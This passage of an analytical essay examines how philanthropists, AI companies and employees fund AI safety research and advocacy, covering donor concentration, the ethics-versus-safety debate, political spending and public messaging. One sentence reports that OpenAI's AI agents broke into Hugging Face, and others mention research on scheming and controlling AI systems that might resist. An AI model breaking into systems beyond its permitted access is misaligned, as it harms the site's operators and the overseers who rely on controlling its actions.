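The school cases needed full-time lawyers for many years, and few volunteers could have done that work. Suzanne Staggenborg studied how professionals affect movements more generally in *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), using documents and interviews to compare 13 organisations in the American abortion-rights movement. Some had paid leaders and formal rules, while others were loose groups of volunteers.

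New groups and tactics came mostly from volunteers and "entrepreneurs", the people who start organisations, and rarely from professionals. Professionals tended to introduce written procedures and a clear division of labour, and organisations with these preferred lobbying and other conventional methods to disruptive protest. Lobbying suits paid staff because they can build up contacts and expertise over several years, and it gives them regular results to report to donors.

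The formal organisations were better at surviving. An informal group could grow quickly in a crisis, but it depended on a few energetic people and struggled when they left or the crisis passed. A formal one could replace its director and carry on. Survival matters a great deal for a cause that goes through Downs's cycle of attention, because a group that survives the years of low interest is ready when interest returns.

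Paid staff also made it easier to work in coalitions. They could attend meetings during the working day and follow up on decisions, which volunteers with other jobs often couldn't. But a coalition is likely to favour the methods of the people who can attend its meetings and run it, and groups that preferred direct action had less influence.

Salaries and formal rules tended to go together, so data from thirteen organisations in one movement can't separate their effects. Paid staff do not always drive volunteers away. A 1994 study by Robert Kleidman found that professionals had varying effects on how many volunteers a movement could mobilise. The effect probably depends on whether staff spend their time recruiting and training people or doing the work themselves.

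Some organisations pay outside companies to recruit for them. In *Activism, Inc.*, the sociologist Dana Fisher interviewed canvassers who knocked on doors for progressive causes while working for a separate company. Fisher argues that this system wears out idealistic young people and damages the movements that use it. A group that raises money this way can also come to depend on thousands of what McCarthy and Zald call isolated constituents.

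### From members to managers

Theda Skocpol's *Diminished Democracy* (2003) describes the same change across American civic life. From the nineteenth century to the 1950s, many of the largest associations had local chapters that sent representatives to state and national meetings. These associations brought together members of different social classes, who learned to run meetings and speak in public. From the 1960s, groups with a head office, professional staff and a mailing list became much more prominent, and many of their supporters only sent money.

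Skocpol attributes the change to direct mail and foundation grants, which made it possible to run a national group without chapters, and to the growth of federal regulation, which favoured groups with experts in Washington. She adds that educated people who might once have led a local lodge could now have a career in advocacy. Her main worry is that such groups pay most attention to the concerns of the well-off people who staff and fund them.

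The GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education, shows what the older associations could do. The American Legion, a veterans' association with posts across the country, drafted a more generous bill than government planners had proposed, and its members pressed Congress to pass it. A modern policy group could write as good a bill but would have far fewer voters to call on. In a 2010 study of local Sierra Club groups, Kenneth Andrews and colleagues also found that committed activists and capable leaders helped make groups effective, although money and favourable local conditions mattered too.

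But the older associations had serious faults, as Skocpol acknowledges. Many excluded black people, and men and women often belonged to separate organisations. Members can also pull an agenda in a bad direction. White unions answered to their members, and Johnson wrote in 1933 that a black worker found it no easier to get into most of them than to get invited to "a white bourgeois dinner party". Staff-run groups can defend people whom most voters dislike, or who are too few or powerless to form a large association. They can also hire the scientists and lawyers that a technical dispute requires.

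Professional staff can also protect a group from its insiders' conflicts of interest. The Garland Fund had almost no professional staff and spent less than 5% of its assets on administration. It relied on its directors' expertise, and because they knew most about the causes they were involved in, they ended up judging grants to their own allies. Paid grant-makers would have cost more, but someone without a stake in the NAACP or the Communist Party could have assessed both sides' proposals.

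## Have a few philanthropic donors set the AI safety agenda?

Unlike the Garland Fund, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) employs specialist grant-makers, but most of its money still comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Some critics think that donors like these have pulled the field towards extinction risk and away from the harms AI already causes. Others think the donors have funded research and quiet policy work generously but left public campaigns short of money.

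### How concentrated is the money?

According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruiting people for the field. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is nearly as much as it committed in all of 2024.

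According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given to all causes since 2011 came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million. Its total that year was a little over $1 billion, so roughly four-fifths still came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

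Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology writer and critic of the AI safety field, has spent years mapping the groups that want strict limits on AI and their donors. In research described by Fortune (2025), she traced more than $1 billion to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She called Moskovitz's organisation "by far" the largest donor. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her research to attack the field.

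In 2025 a former employee of an AI safety lobbying group guessed that the field spent about $800 million a year, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Coefficient Giving's $351 million would be 44% of $800 million, and between 18% and 88% across the range. It is clearly a very large funder, but outsiders can't estimate its share with much precision.

Grant decisions are concentrated too. To move faster, Coefficient Giving now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated the proposal. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The faster process spares applicants months of waiting, but fewer people can catch a mistake.

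New donors could dilute this concentration, but much of the expected money depends on the stock-market value of AI companies, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth also depends on those companies' value.

### Did donors draw the field away from present harms?

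Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can appeal against. Some of them argue that if donors give enormous weight to a small chance of extinction, limited talent, money and attention go to preventing a speculative disaster, while people whom AI is already harming, often from marginalised groups, have to wait. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

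In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that the AI safety community used "political and monetary influence" to turn politicians' attention from present harms to existential risks. Silva draws on a 2023 paper by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group whose members share commitments, methods and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. People in AI safety also share funders. On this account, donors can influence the field without telling anyone what to think, by funding the careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions through which newcomers learn which questions the community considers important.

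The two sides also disagree about what the field is for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. On this view, research on a biased hiring system would qualify as easily as research on a system that might escape human control. They argue that this view is hard to reconcile with how people in the field talk. Someone who holds the broader view may therefore think that a donor who funds "AI safety" in the narrower sense is neglecting much of the field.

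AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own camp. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Separate funding could cause this split, but so could different training and methods, and Roytburg and Miller did not examine who funded the papers.

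Silva's data are a better test of whether safety displaced ethics. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences.

| Papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| AI ethics, focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 times |

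Safety research overtook ethics research, but ethics research also grew faster than the conferences did, so these numbers are little evidence that it lost researchers to safety. As with foreign aid for diseases other than AIDS, ethics research might have grown even faster without competition from a more popular field. Counts of papers are also a poor measure of politicians' attention, which is Silva's main concern.

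The distraction argument is most plausible for legislators' attention, since they have time for only a few problems at once. It is weaker for money, because it assumes that the donors would otherwise have paid for work on AI's present harms. Coefficient Giving's other large programmes are in global health and farm animal welfare. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never worried about AI, the money would more likely have gone to those causes than to studies of biased algorithms.

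Silva found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because Silva classified most research on social bias as ethics. But Silva also checked the wording of abstracts separately from the categories, and only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm as a safety issue. Even papers showing that toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics issue.

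Another of Silva's results counts against the idea that donors turned research towards catastrophic risks. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling AI systems that might resist, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to behave well. Those subjects matter both to people who fear extinction and to companies that want reliable products. However, the sample would miss anything that donor-funded research groups published outside the ten conferences.

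AI companies may have influenced this research as much as donors have. Silva points out that leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that these frameworks affect which tests researchers build. Most of the frameworks have no threshold that would make a company act if its model treated racial groups unequally.

### Donors and grantees who already agreed

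The main reply to the ethics critics is that donors and grantees already held the same view before any grants were made. The chronology supports this. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to philosophical arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a community began forming around such ideas in the early 2000s, years before Moskovitz and Tuna started giving. As with black protest and the foundations, the movement came before most of the funding.

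Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago, when others found this "really weird". It reasoned that an improbable event could deserve attention if its consequences were large enough. Berger thinks philanthropy is well suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority vote or attract paying customers. A funder that thinks this way has less reason than most campaign groups to follow public opinion.

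The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues suggests that people who don't receive grants also worry about extinction. And the field survived the sudden loss of a large donor when Bankman-Fried's Future Fund closed in 2022 as FTX went bankrupt. If people in the field had only been saying what Bankman-Fried wanted to hear, many of them would probably have moved to other subjects. This is a weak test, though, because other donors with much the same views remained.

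Convictions can also change after the money arrives. Berger joined the organisation to research global health and was a bit sceptical of its interest in AI. He now describes its early grants as "quite prescient". Progress in AI gives him good reasons to change his mind, but his colleagues may have influenced him too. Even he might find it hard to separate their influence from those reasons.

Fieldbuilding makes it harder to tell whether donors only choose people who already agree with them. Suppose a student takes a course that a donor pays for, comes to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and later applies to the same donor for a research grant. The student sincerely agrees with the donor, but the donor helped to produce that agreement. Berger says Coefficient Giving funds "a lot of the EA infrastructure", meaning organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that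 tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. A course may persuade people because its arguments are right. Universities also influence their students' opinions, though they seldom get most of their money from one couple.

Coefficient Giving also helps to create organisations, which is a strong form of channelling. It writes that helping to start an organisation is part of the job "when we think an organization should exist and doesn't". Berger says AI safety groups such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

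The funder comes closer to changing an existing group's work when it encourages the group to plan something larger, and it says it is "especially proud" of cases in which its staff persuaded groups to do so. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million renewal over three years, and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. If Epoch AI had long wanted to study economics, the grant let it do more of what it liked, but if the idea came from the funder, the grant changed its agenda, perhaps for the better. Early drafts of the proposal would show whose idea it was.

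On the available evidence, donors have had a large effect on which AI safety work gets done, mostly by choosing which groups to fund and by creating new ones. There is no well-documented case like the NAACP's, in which a group replaced its own priorities with its funder's.

### Did donors neglect public campaigns?

The second complaint comes from inside the field, whose members have historically worked behind the scenes, an approach Transformer calls the "inside game". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises a technical community for sounding the alarm before building a coalition that ordinary people could join. Campaigners blame the funders for part of this.

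Their main example is the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI systems, and it talked openly about catastrophic risk. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and three times an office accepted its edits to a draft bill. Most of the field's institutional donors turned it down, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, supported it.

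A former employee who wrote about the closure at first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general. After talking to people who knew the funders, the writer concluded that the funders set a very high bar for advocacy, and that the group's own mistakes had mattered more than the writer had thought. The group had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and two members of its founding team left early. These admissions are more believable because the writer was asking readers to donate to advocacy. They make the closure poor evidence of a bias against campaigning, because a funder could have rejected this group and still backed a better-run one. Open Philanthropy did recommend a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

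The group's executive director offered broader evidence. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, the director counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count left out the director's own ten staff, who would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1 if all of them were advocates. It also left out dozens of British researchers whose work might be useful to American legislators, and including them would have raised the ratio. The director relied largely on job titles and did not publish the list of names, so others cannot easily check the judgements, but even a fair number of errors would probably still leave a large imbalance.

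The director argued that the imbalance is a mistake because governance researchers produce more good ideas than the few advocates can carry to Congress, and that many of the researchers should change jobs. The director compared them to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can help a thousand carpenters but five can do little for a single carpenter. This argument holds only if research is useless until an advocate takes it to a legislator, but a company or a regulator can act on a safety test without being lobbied. A campaign for a badly designed law may also be worse than no campaign.

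Funding estimates are much rougher. The former employee thought that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, with a best guess of about 2.5%, or $20 million a year. Many grants are private, and political grants are probably among the most likely to stay private. The estimate also predates the large sums that Public First Action raised for the 2026 elections, although much of that money came from Anthropic rather than philanthropists.

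Grassroots groups still get very little money. In November 2026 Gates argued that grassroots work may be the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates added that a group short of money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and pass up chances to act. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* calls movement-building "badly neglected" and asks readers to fund more of it. PauseAI US, which has three staff, has projected an annual budget of $440,000. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, or about 80 times PauseAI US's budget per year. Some of that gap reflects the cost of computing power and specialists' salaries.

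Nearly all these witnesses wanted money for themselves or for work like theirs. The executive director published the count while the group was running out of funds, and most of the groups in Gates's round-up wrote their own descriptions, which nobody had checked. This is a good reason to discount their claims about how much more they could achieve, but less reason to doubt that they have little money, which their budgets confirm.

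### Why funders might prefer research

Funders have said less about this in public than the campaigners have. According to the former employee, they worry that a clumsy group will use up legislators' patience, and that a campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) replies that politicians who adopt a popular issue look better for it, and the issue stays popular. As evidence, garrison cites President Trump's retreat on tariffs after intense partisan criticism. A few such examples can't settle the matter, and a bill that needs votes from both parties could still lose votes if one party came to see it as the other's project.

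The law also favours research, because many foundations, workplace giving schemes and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that let people give over time) cannot give to a 501(c)(4). A foundation that liked research and lobbying equally would still find research easier to fund.

Berger's explanation is that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained. This plan is reasonable if there is time to carry it out. But Coefficient Giving believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and regulators that do not yet exist may not be set up in time to hire those people. Besides supporting technical research, the organisation works on AI policy, and it recently recruited Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington.

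A shortage of staff time may matter as much. Coefficient Giving says this is its main constraint. A grant-maker can spend a week on a $200,000 proposal or on one for $20 million, and an organisation trying to commit $1 billion in a year has good reason to choose the larger. Small volunteer groups would therefore lose out even if the funder's staff admired them.

The campaigners mostly describe donors who refused funding, which is again a form of selection. But refusals can affect the groups that remain. The Center for AI Policy's director complained that some organisations worried about catastrophic risk presented themselves as ordinary national-security think tanks, partly to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. The director thought this was self-defeating, since a legislator who took them for ordinary think tanks would have no reason to call them in an AI emergency.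 The director described these groups as changing their message to suit Congress, and did not claim that any donor had asked them to.

The former employee went further and wrote that there was no advocacy group left that focused fully on catastrophic risk and was willing to describe it in those terms. That is an exaggeration, since PauseAI US was openly calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence and had held more than 100 meetings with policymakers.

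## What happens when AI companies and their staff pay for advocacy?

Unlike the philanthropists who fund most AI safety research, Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, and they stand to gain or lose from the laws that advocacy groups help to pass. Employees who own shares in these companies have a similar stake, even when they give their own money.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action. It said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations that opposed AI safeguards and that there were few organised efforts on the other side. It wanted developers to be more open about their models, export controls on AI chips, rules aimed first at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a strong federal law. It opposed letting federal law override state AI laws, known as preemption, unless Congress enacted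 stronger safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, partly to "raise the salience" of the debate. By then it thought openness was not enough and wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic and the group kept quiet about this condition for two months, while newspapers reported that Anthropic's money would fund election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the condition only when asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. According to Transformer, the misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action, because politicians believed it had more to spend on elections than it did.

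The condition restricts the group less than one might expect. A 501(c)(4) usually has to keep election work below half of its spending, so every Anthropic dollar spent on public education lets the group spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. By early November, the group had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, according to filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

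Most of the people who supplied that money are unknown. In April, when the group had more than $50 million, Anthropic was its only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The few named people who gave directly to the super PACs include two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei gave $1 million (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026), which can be spent on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes the secrecy as ironic because the group wants AI companies to be more open.

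Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, but the published totals do not support this. By those totals, the company's share was less than a quarter at the end of June and no more than 40% after the second gift ($40 million of at least $100 million). Losing a donor with a 40% share would still hurt the network. The totals come from the group itself, and outsiders can't check them without a list of donors.

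### Do the donor and the group want the same things?

They have taken much the same position on preemption. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive law (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). The group has fought attempts to override state laws without such a law in place.

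Critics think Anthropic is paying for rules that suit it. 404 Media quotes David Sacks accusing the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. A commercial motive is also plausible, since export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as protect national security. Anthropic replies that the policies would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that rules on openness should spare smaller developers.

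These critics have shown only a motive. Public First Action started in 2025, before Anthropic gave it anything, and the company seems to have chosen a group that already agreed with it (channelling) rather than changed the group's views (capture).

Donors and the groups they fund may now have a real conflict. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though Anthropic had said in July that it supported several states' transparency laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could stop a dangerous model only if it persuaded a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The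 risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, companies could pay their own evaluators, who would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the draft read like "business interests winning out" over safety and was worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress.

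Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. The company also told legislators that it would rewrite the wording on preemption, which was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill shows Congress what a company is prepared to accept.

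The draft is evidence about Anthropic's own demands, but not yet about those of Public First Action, the group it funds. It does give outsiders a good test of the group's independence, because they can compare how hard the group fights this kind of preemption when Anthropic proposes it and when another company does.

### Leading the Future and OpenAI's staff

Some donors give to Public First Action in response to its main opponent, Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025 that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that they had raised $20 million in ten days in June because people were angry about the other side's spending. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the Public First network, said Leading the Future had motivated him too.

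| | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs | Super PAC that funds other super PACs and a 501(c)(4) |
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $80 million by June 2026 | $125 million by the end of 2025 |
| Best-known donors | Anthropic | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna |
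| Disclosure | Most donors unnamed | Super PAC names its donors; its 501(c)(4) need not |
| Preemption | Only under a comprehensive federal law | Wants one national framework |

Leading the Future supported New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor had weakened its reporting requirements and penalties. It also spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version and was running for Congress. Its donors have an obvious financial interest in weaker regulation, but they did not have to change the group's position, because they had founded it to promote that one.

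Brockman gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI maintained that it was staying out of the elections, but many of its employees were still unhappy. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation because of the backlash from staff. According to Carson, some employees of OpenAI and Google have also given to Public First Action.

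This is the best evidence that employees can affect political funding without giving money themselves. An AI company cannot easily replace its researchers, so its leaders have reason to listen to them. But the staff should not get all the credit for Leading the Future's troubles. The super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, but another large donor, Ron Conway, also came to regret giving, and voters were turning against its position. Hashim and Irwin also have some reason to emphasise the protest's effect, because their publication, Transformer, had helped to stir it up.

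The employees' protest is also evidence that people at AI companies don't always support whatever raises the value of their shares. An OpenAI employee who cared only about money would probably have welcomed Brockman's donation.

### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

A company can also ally with a group that has opposed it. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill in 2025 to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's added bans on children's use of some AI systems. Under the terms of both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail.

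On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive such effort in the country and said it had written the text. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control, and stop both advertising to children and encouraging them to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Independent auditors would have checked the companies every year.

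In the merger, Common Sense Media gave up its demands for a ban on mobile phones in schools and a right for families to sue AI companies whose chatbots caused harm, according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The second concession mattered a great deal to OpenAI, which was already facing lawsuits from families.

In interviews in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, each side explained what it hoped to gain. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, legislators and parents, and that trust was important for OpenAI's "societal license". Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said he was interested in any strategy that would get protections for children into law.

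Steyer also said that voters of every party overwhelmingly supported stronger protections. Even so, giving up the right to sue may have been sensible, because OpenAI could otherwise have spent heavily on a weaker measure with an equally appealing name. That measure would have cancelled the stronger one if it had received just one more vote than the stronger one did. The deal is clear evidence that a company's involvement changed a group's demands, but it looks more like bargaining with an opponent than obeying a donor.

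Other campaigners thought the measure conceded too much. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined child-safety groups in a letter to OpenAI arguing that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that a company with OpenAI's record should not write the rules. Another critic, quoted by LAist, warned that once voters had approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change it, even if new dangers appeared.

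The plan for a public vote stalled within five weeks. On 12 February the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and the AI advocacy group Encode jointly welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. OpenAI seems to have put the measure on hold without formally cancelling it, since EPIC and its allies were still asking for a full withdrawal in March. The debate moved to the state legislature. In September Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online, including one that limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots (MLex, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

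### The coalition whose members didn't know who was paying

OpenAI also funded a campaign group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the proposed law, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. The coalition asked child-safety groups around the country to endorse a list of policies, and several agreed without realising that OpenAI was behind the request. One organiser called the experience "a very grimy feeling", and at least two groups withdrew when they learned of OpenAI's role.

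That quotation comes from Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which has a misleading headline. OpenAI was funding the coalition, and the groups were publicly backing it. They may have sincerely supported the policies they endorsed, so the funding need not have changed their demands. The arrangement harmed anyone who took the list of supporters as a sign that independent groups had come together on their own.

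OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with the state in January, discloses the company's role in the committee's full name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But the coalition's public materials didn't mention the company, and a small charity is unlikely to search California's campaign-finance records before replying to a friendly email.

The form lists Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, as the company's contact. In a separate dispute, O'Leary defended OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and other small groups that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes her as wanting "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk or Meta. OpenAI had become suspicious of one group partly because its chair lived in a house owned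 by Tesla Place, LLC. The owners had named that company after the street.

OpenAI made a weak case that Musk was secretly backing the groups, but O'Leary also asked whether the groups' funders owned shares in OpenAI's competitors. That is a fair question for any AI safety group, and it will matter more as employees of AI companies start to give away their wealth.

### When a watchdog's income depends on the company it watches

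Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a share sale worth about $6 billion has let employees cash out some of their holdings. According to Stan, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends each year.

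The projection covers donations to every cause, including hospitals and universities, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. If donors gave the field 1%, it would receive $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025. At 5%, it would receive $2 billion a year.

This money creates a conflict of interest even if donors demand nothing. Suppose employees of an AI company give a watchdog a fixed number of shares each year, currently worth $10 million. The watchdog would get $20 million a year if the share price doubled, but only $5 million if it published evidence that led to a strict law and the price halved. Its staff could see, without being told, that some of them might lose their jobs if they published a damaging finding.

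Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative" of the AI companies' valuations, meaning that the supply of scrutiny rises and falls with those valuations. The organisations that provide it can be closely connected to the companies. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Redwood's main funder, Coefficient Giving, hopes to direct much more money from people who have grown rich from companies like OpenAI.

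The conflict of interest is probably weak for most findings. One unfavourable safety test result is unlikely to affect the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and donors who worry about AI may want their employer to face tough scrutiny. The conflict is much stronger for a group deciding whether to call for a halt to AI development, because a successful campaign could destroy most of its donors' wealth. Donors' financial interests could also encourage advocacy, since Anthropic's shareholders might profit from a campaign that damaged OpenAI.

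Groups and donors can reduce the problem. If a donor sells shares before giving and pays for several years in advance, the recipient loses nothing if the share price falls. METR goes further by banning gifts from employees of the leading companies, but some of the foundation money it relies on may depend on AI companies too.

There is no documented case of an AI watchdog softening a finding to protect the value of its donors' shares. But growing donations from AI company employees could still change the balance of the field, even if no existing group changes its views, by leaving the groups that want to halt AI development further behind the rest in funding.

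### Too much money for too few organisations

In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht argued that employees of AI companies would soon have far more money to give than Washington's AI safety groups could use well. Only a handful of organisations have experienced political staff and a good reputation. New donors will give to them because they have no alternative, and as these groups grow, their size will attract more donors.

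Leicht thinks this has committed the field to one political bet. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have created a national version of the strongest state rules on advanced AI in exchange for preempting many state laws. The main safety groups rejected it. Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and ignored the draft's safety provisions.

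Leicht says the groups rejected the draft because they expected public concern to win them a better deal later, and because they had allied themselves with child-safety campaigners, trade unions and populists who would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on advanced AI. But a legislator who wants to try a different compromise may now expect hostile advertising from the people who care most about the problem. Leicht admits to liking the draft, which is a reason for some caution about how much harm its rejection did.

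Supporters of consolidation reply that Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. They therefore think that a single well-funded strategy has some chance of success, and that splitting the money among a dozen small ones would waste it.

Leicht replies that political spending helps little once a group has enough to interest politicians and give them a message that works. Further money goes into expensive contests, where it attracts opposing money. His main example is Bores's race in New York, where about $19 million in support was not enough to win. One defeat can't show that money is useless in elections, since Bores might have done much worse without it. Leading the Future is a better example for his argument, because the large, visible fund brought its opponents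 donors and publicity.

The shortage of organisations also has an advantage that Leicht does not discuss. When many donors compete to fund a few groups, a group can turn down a donor who wants to change its agenda. If donors had dozens of groups to choose from, each group would have to work harder to please them. Leicht wants new groups to represent donors' beliefs more faithfully, and suggests that donors write down the policies they care about and pledge money to whoever will promote them. This would protect the field against one bad strategy, but give a few thousand wealthy AI employees even more influence over the policies it promotes.

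Some of the variety Leicht wanted had arrived by October. Guardrails Alliance was spending against candidates backed by Leading the Future, and another new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending.

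## Which AI risks move the public to act?

A group funded by a few large gifts can ignore public opinion for years, but one that relies on marchers, small donors or votes needs to know which dangers will move people to act. The claim that the public pulls AI safety groups away from extinction risk depends on extinction being a poor recruiting message. Two message experiments, one American and one British, mostly suggest that it is, though their results differ on which message works best.

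### Jobs and children in an American test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. A message scored above zero if people chose it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

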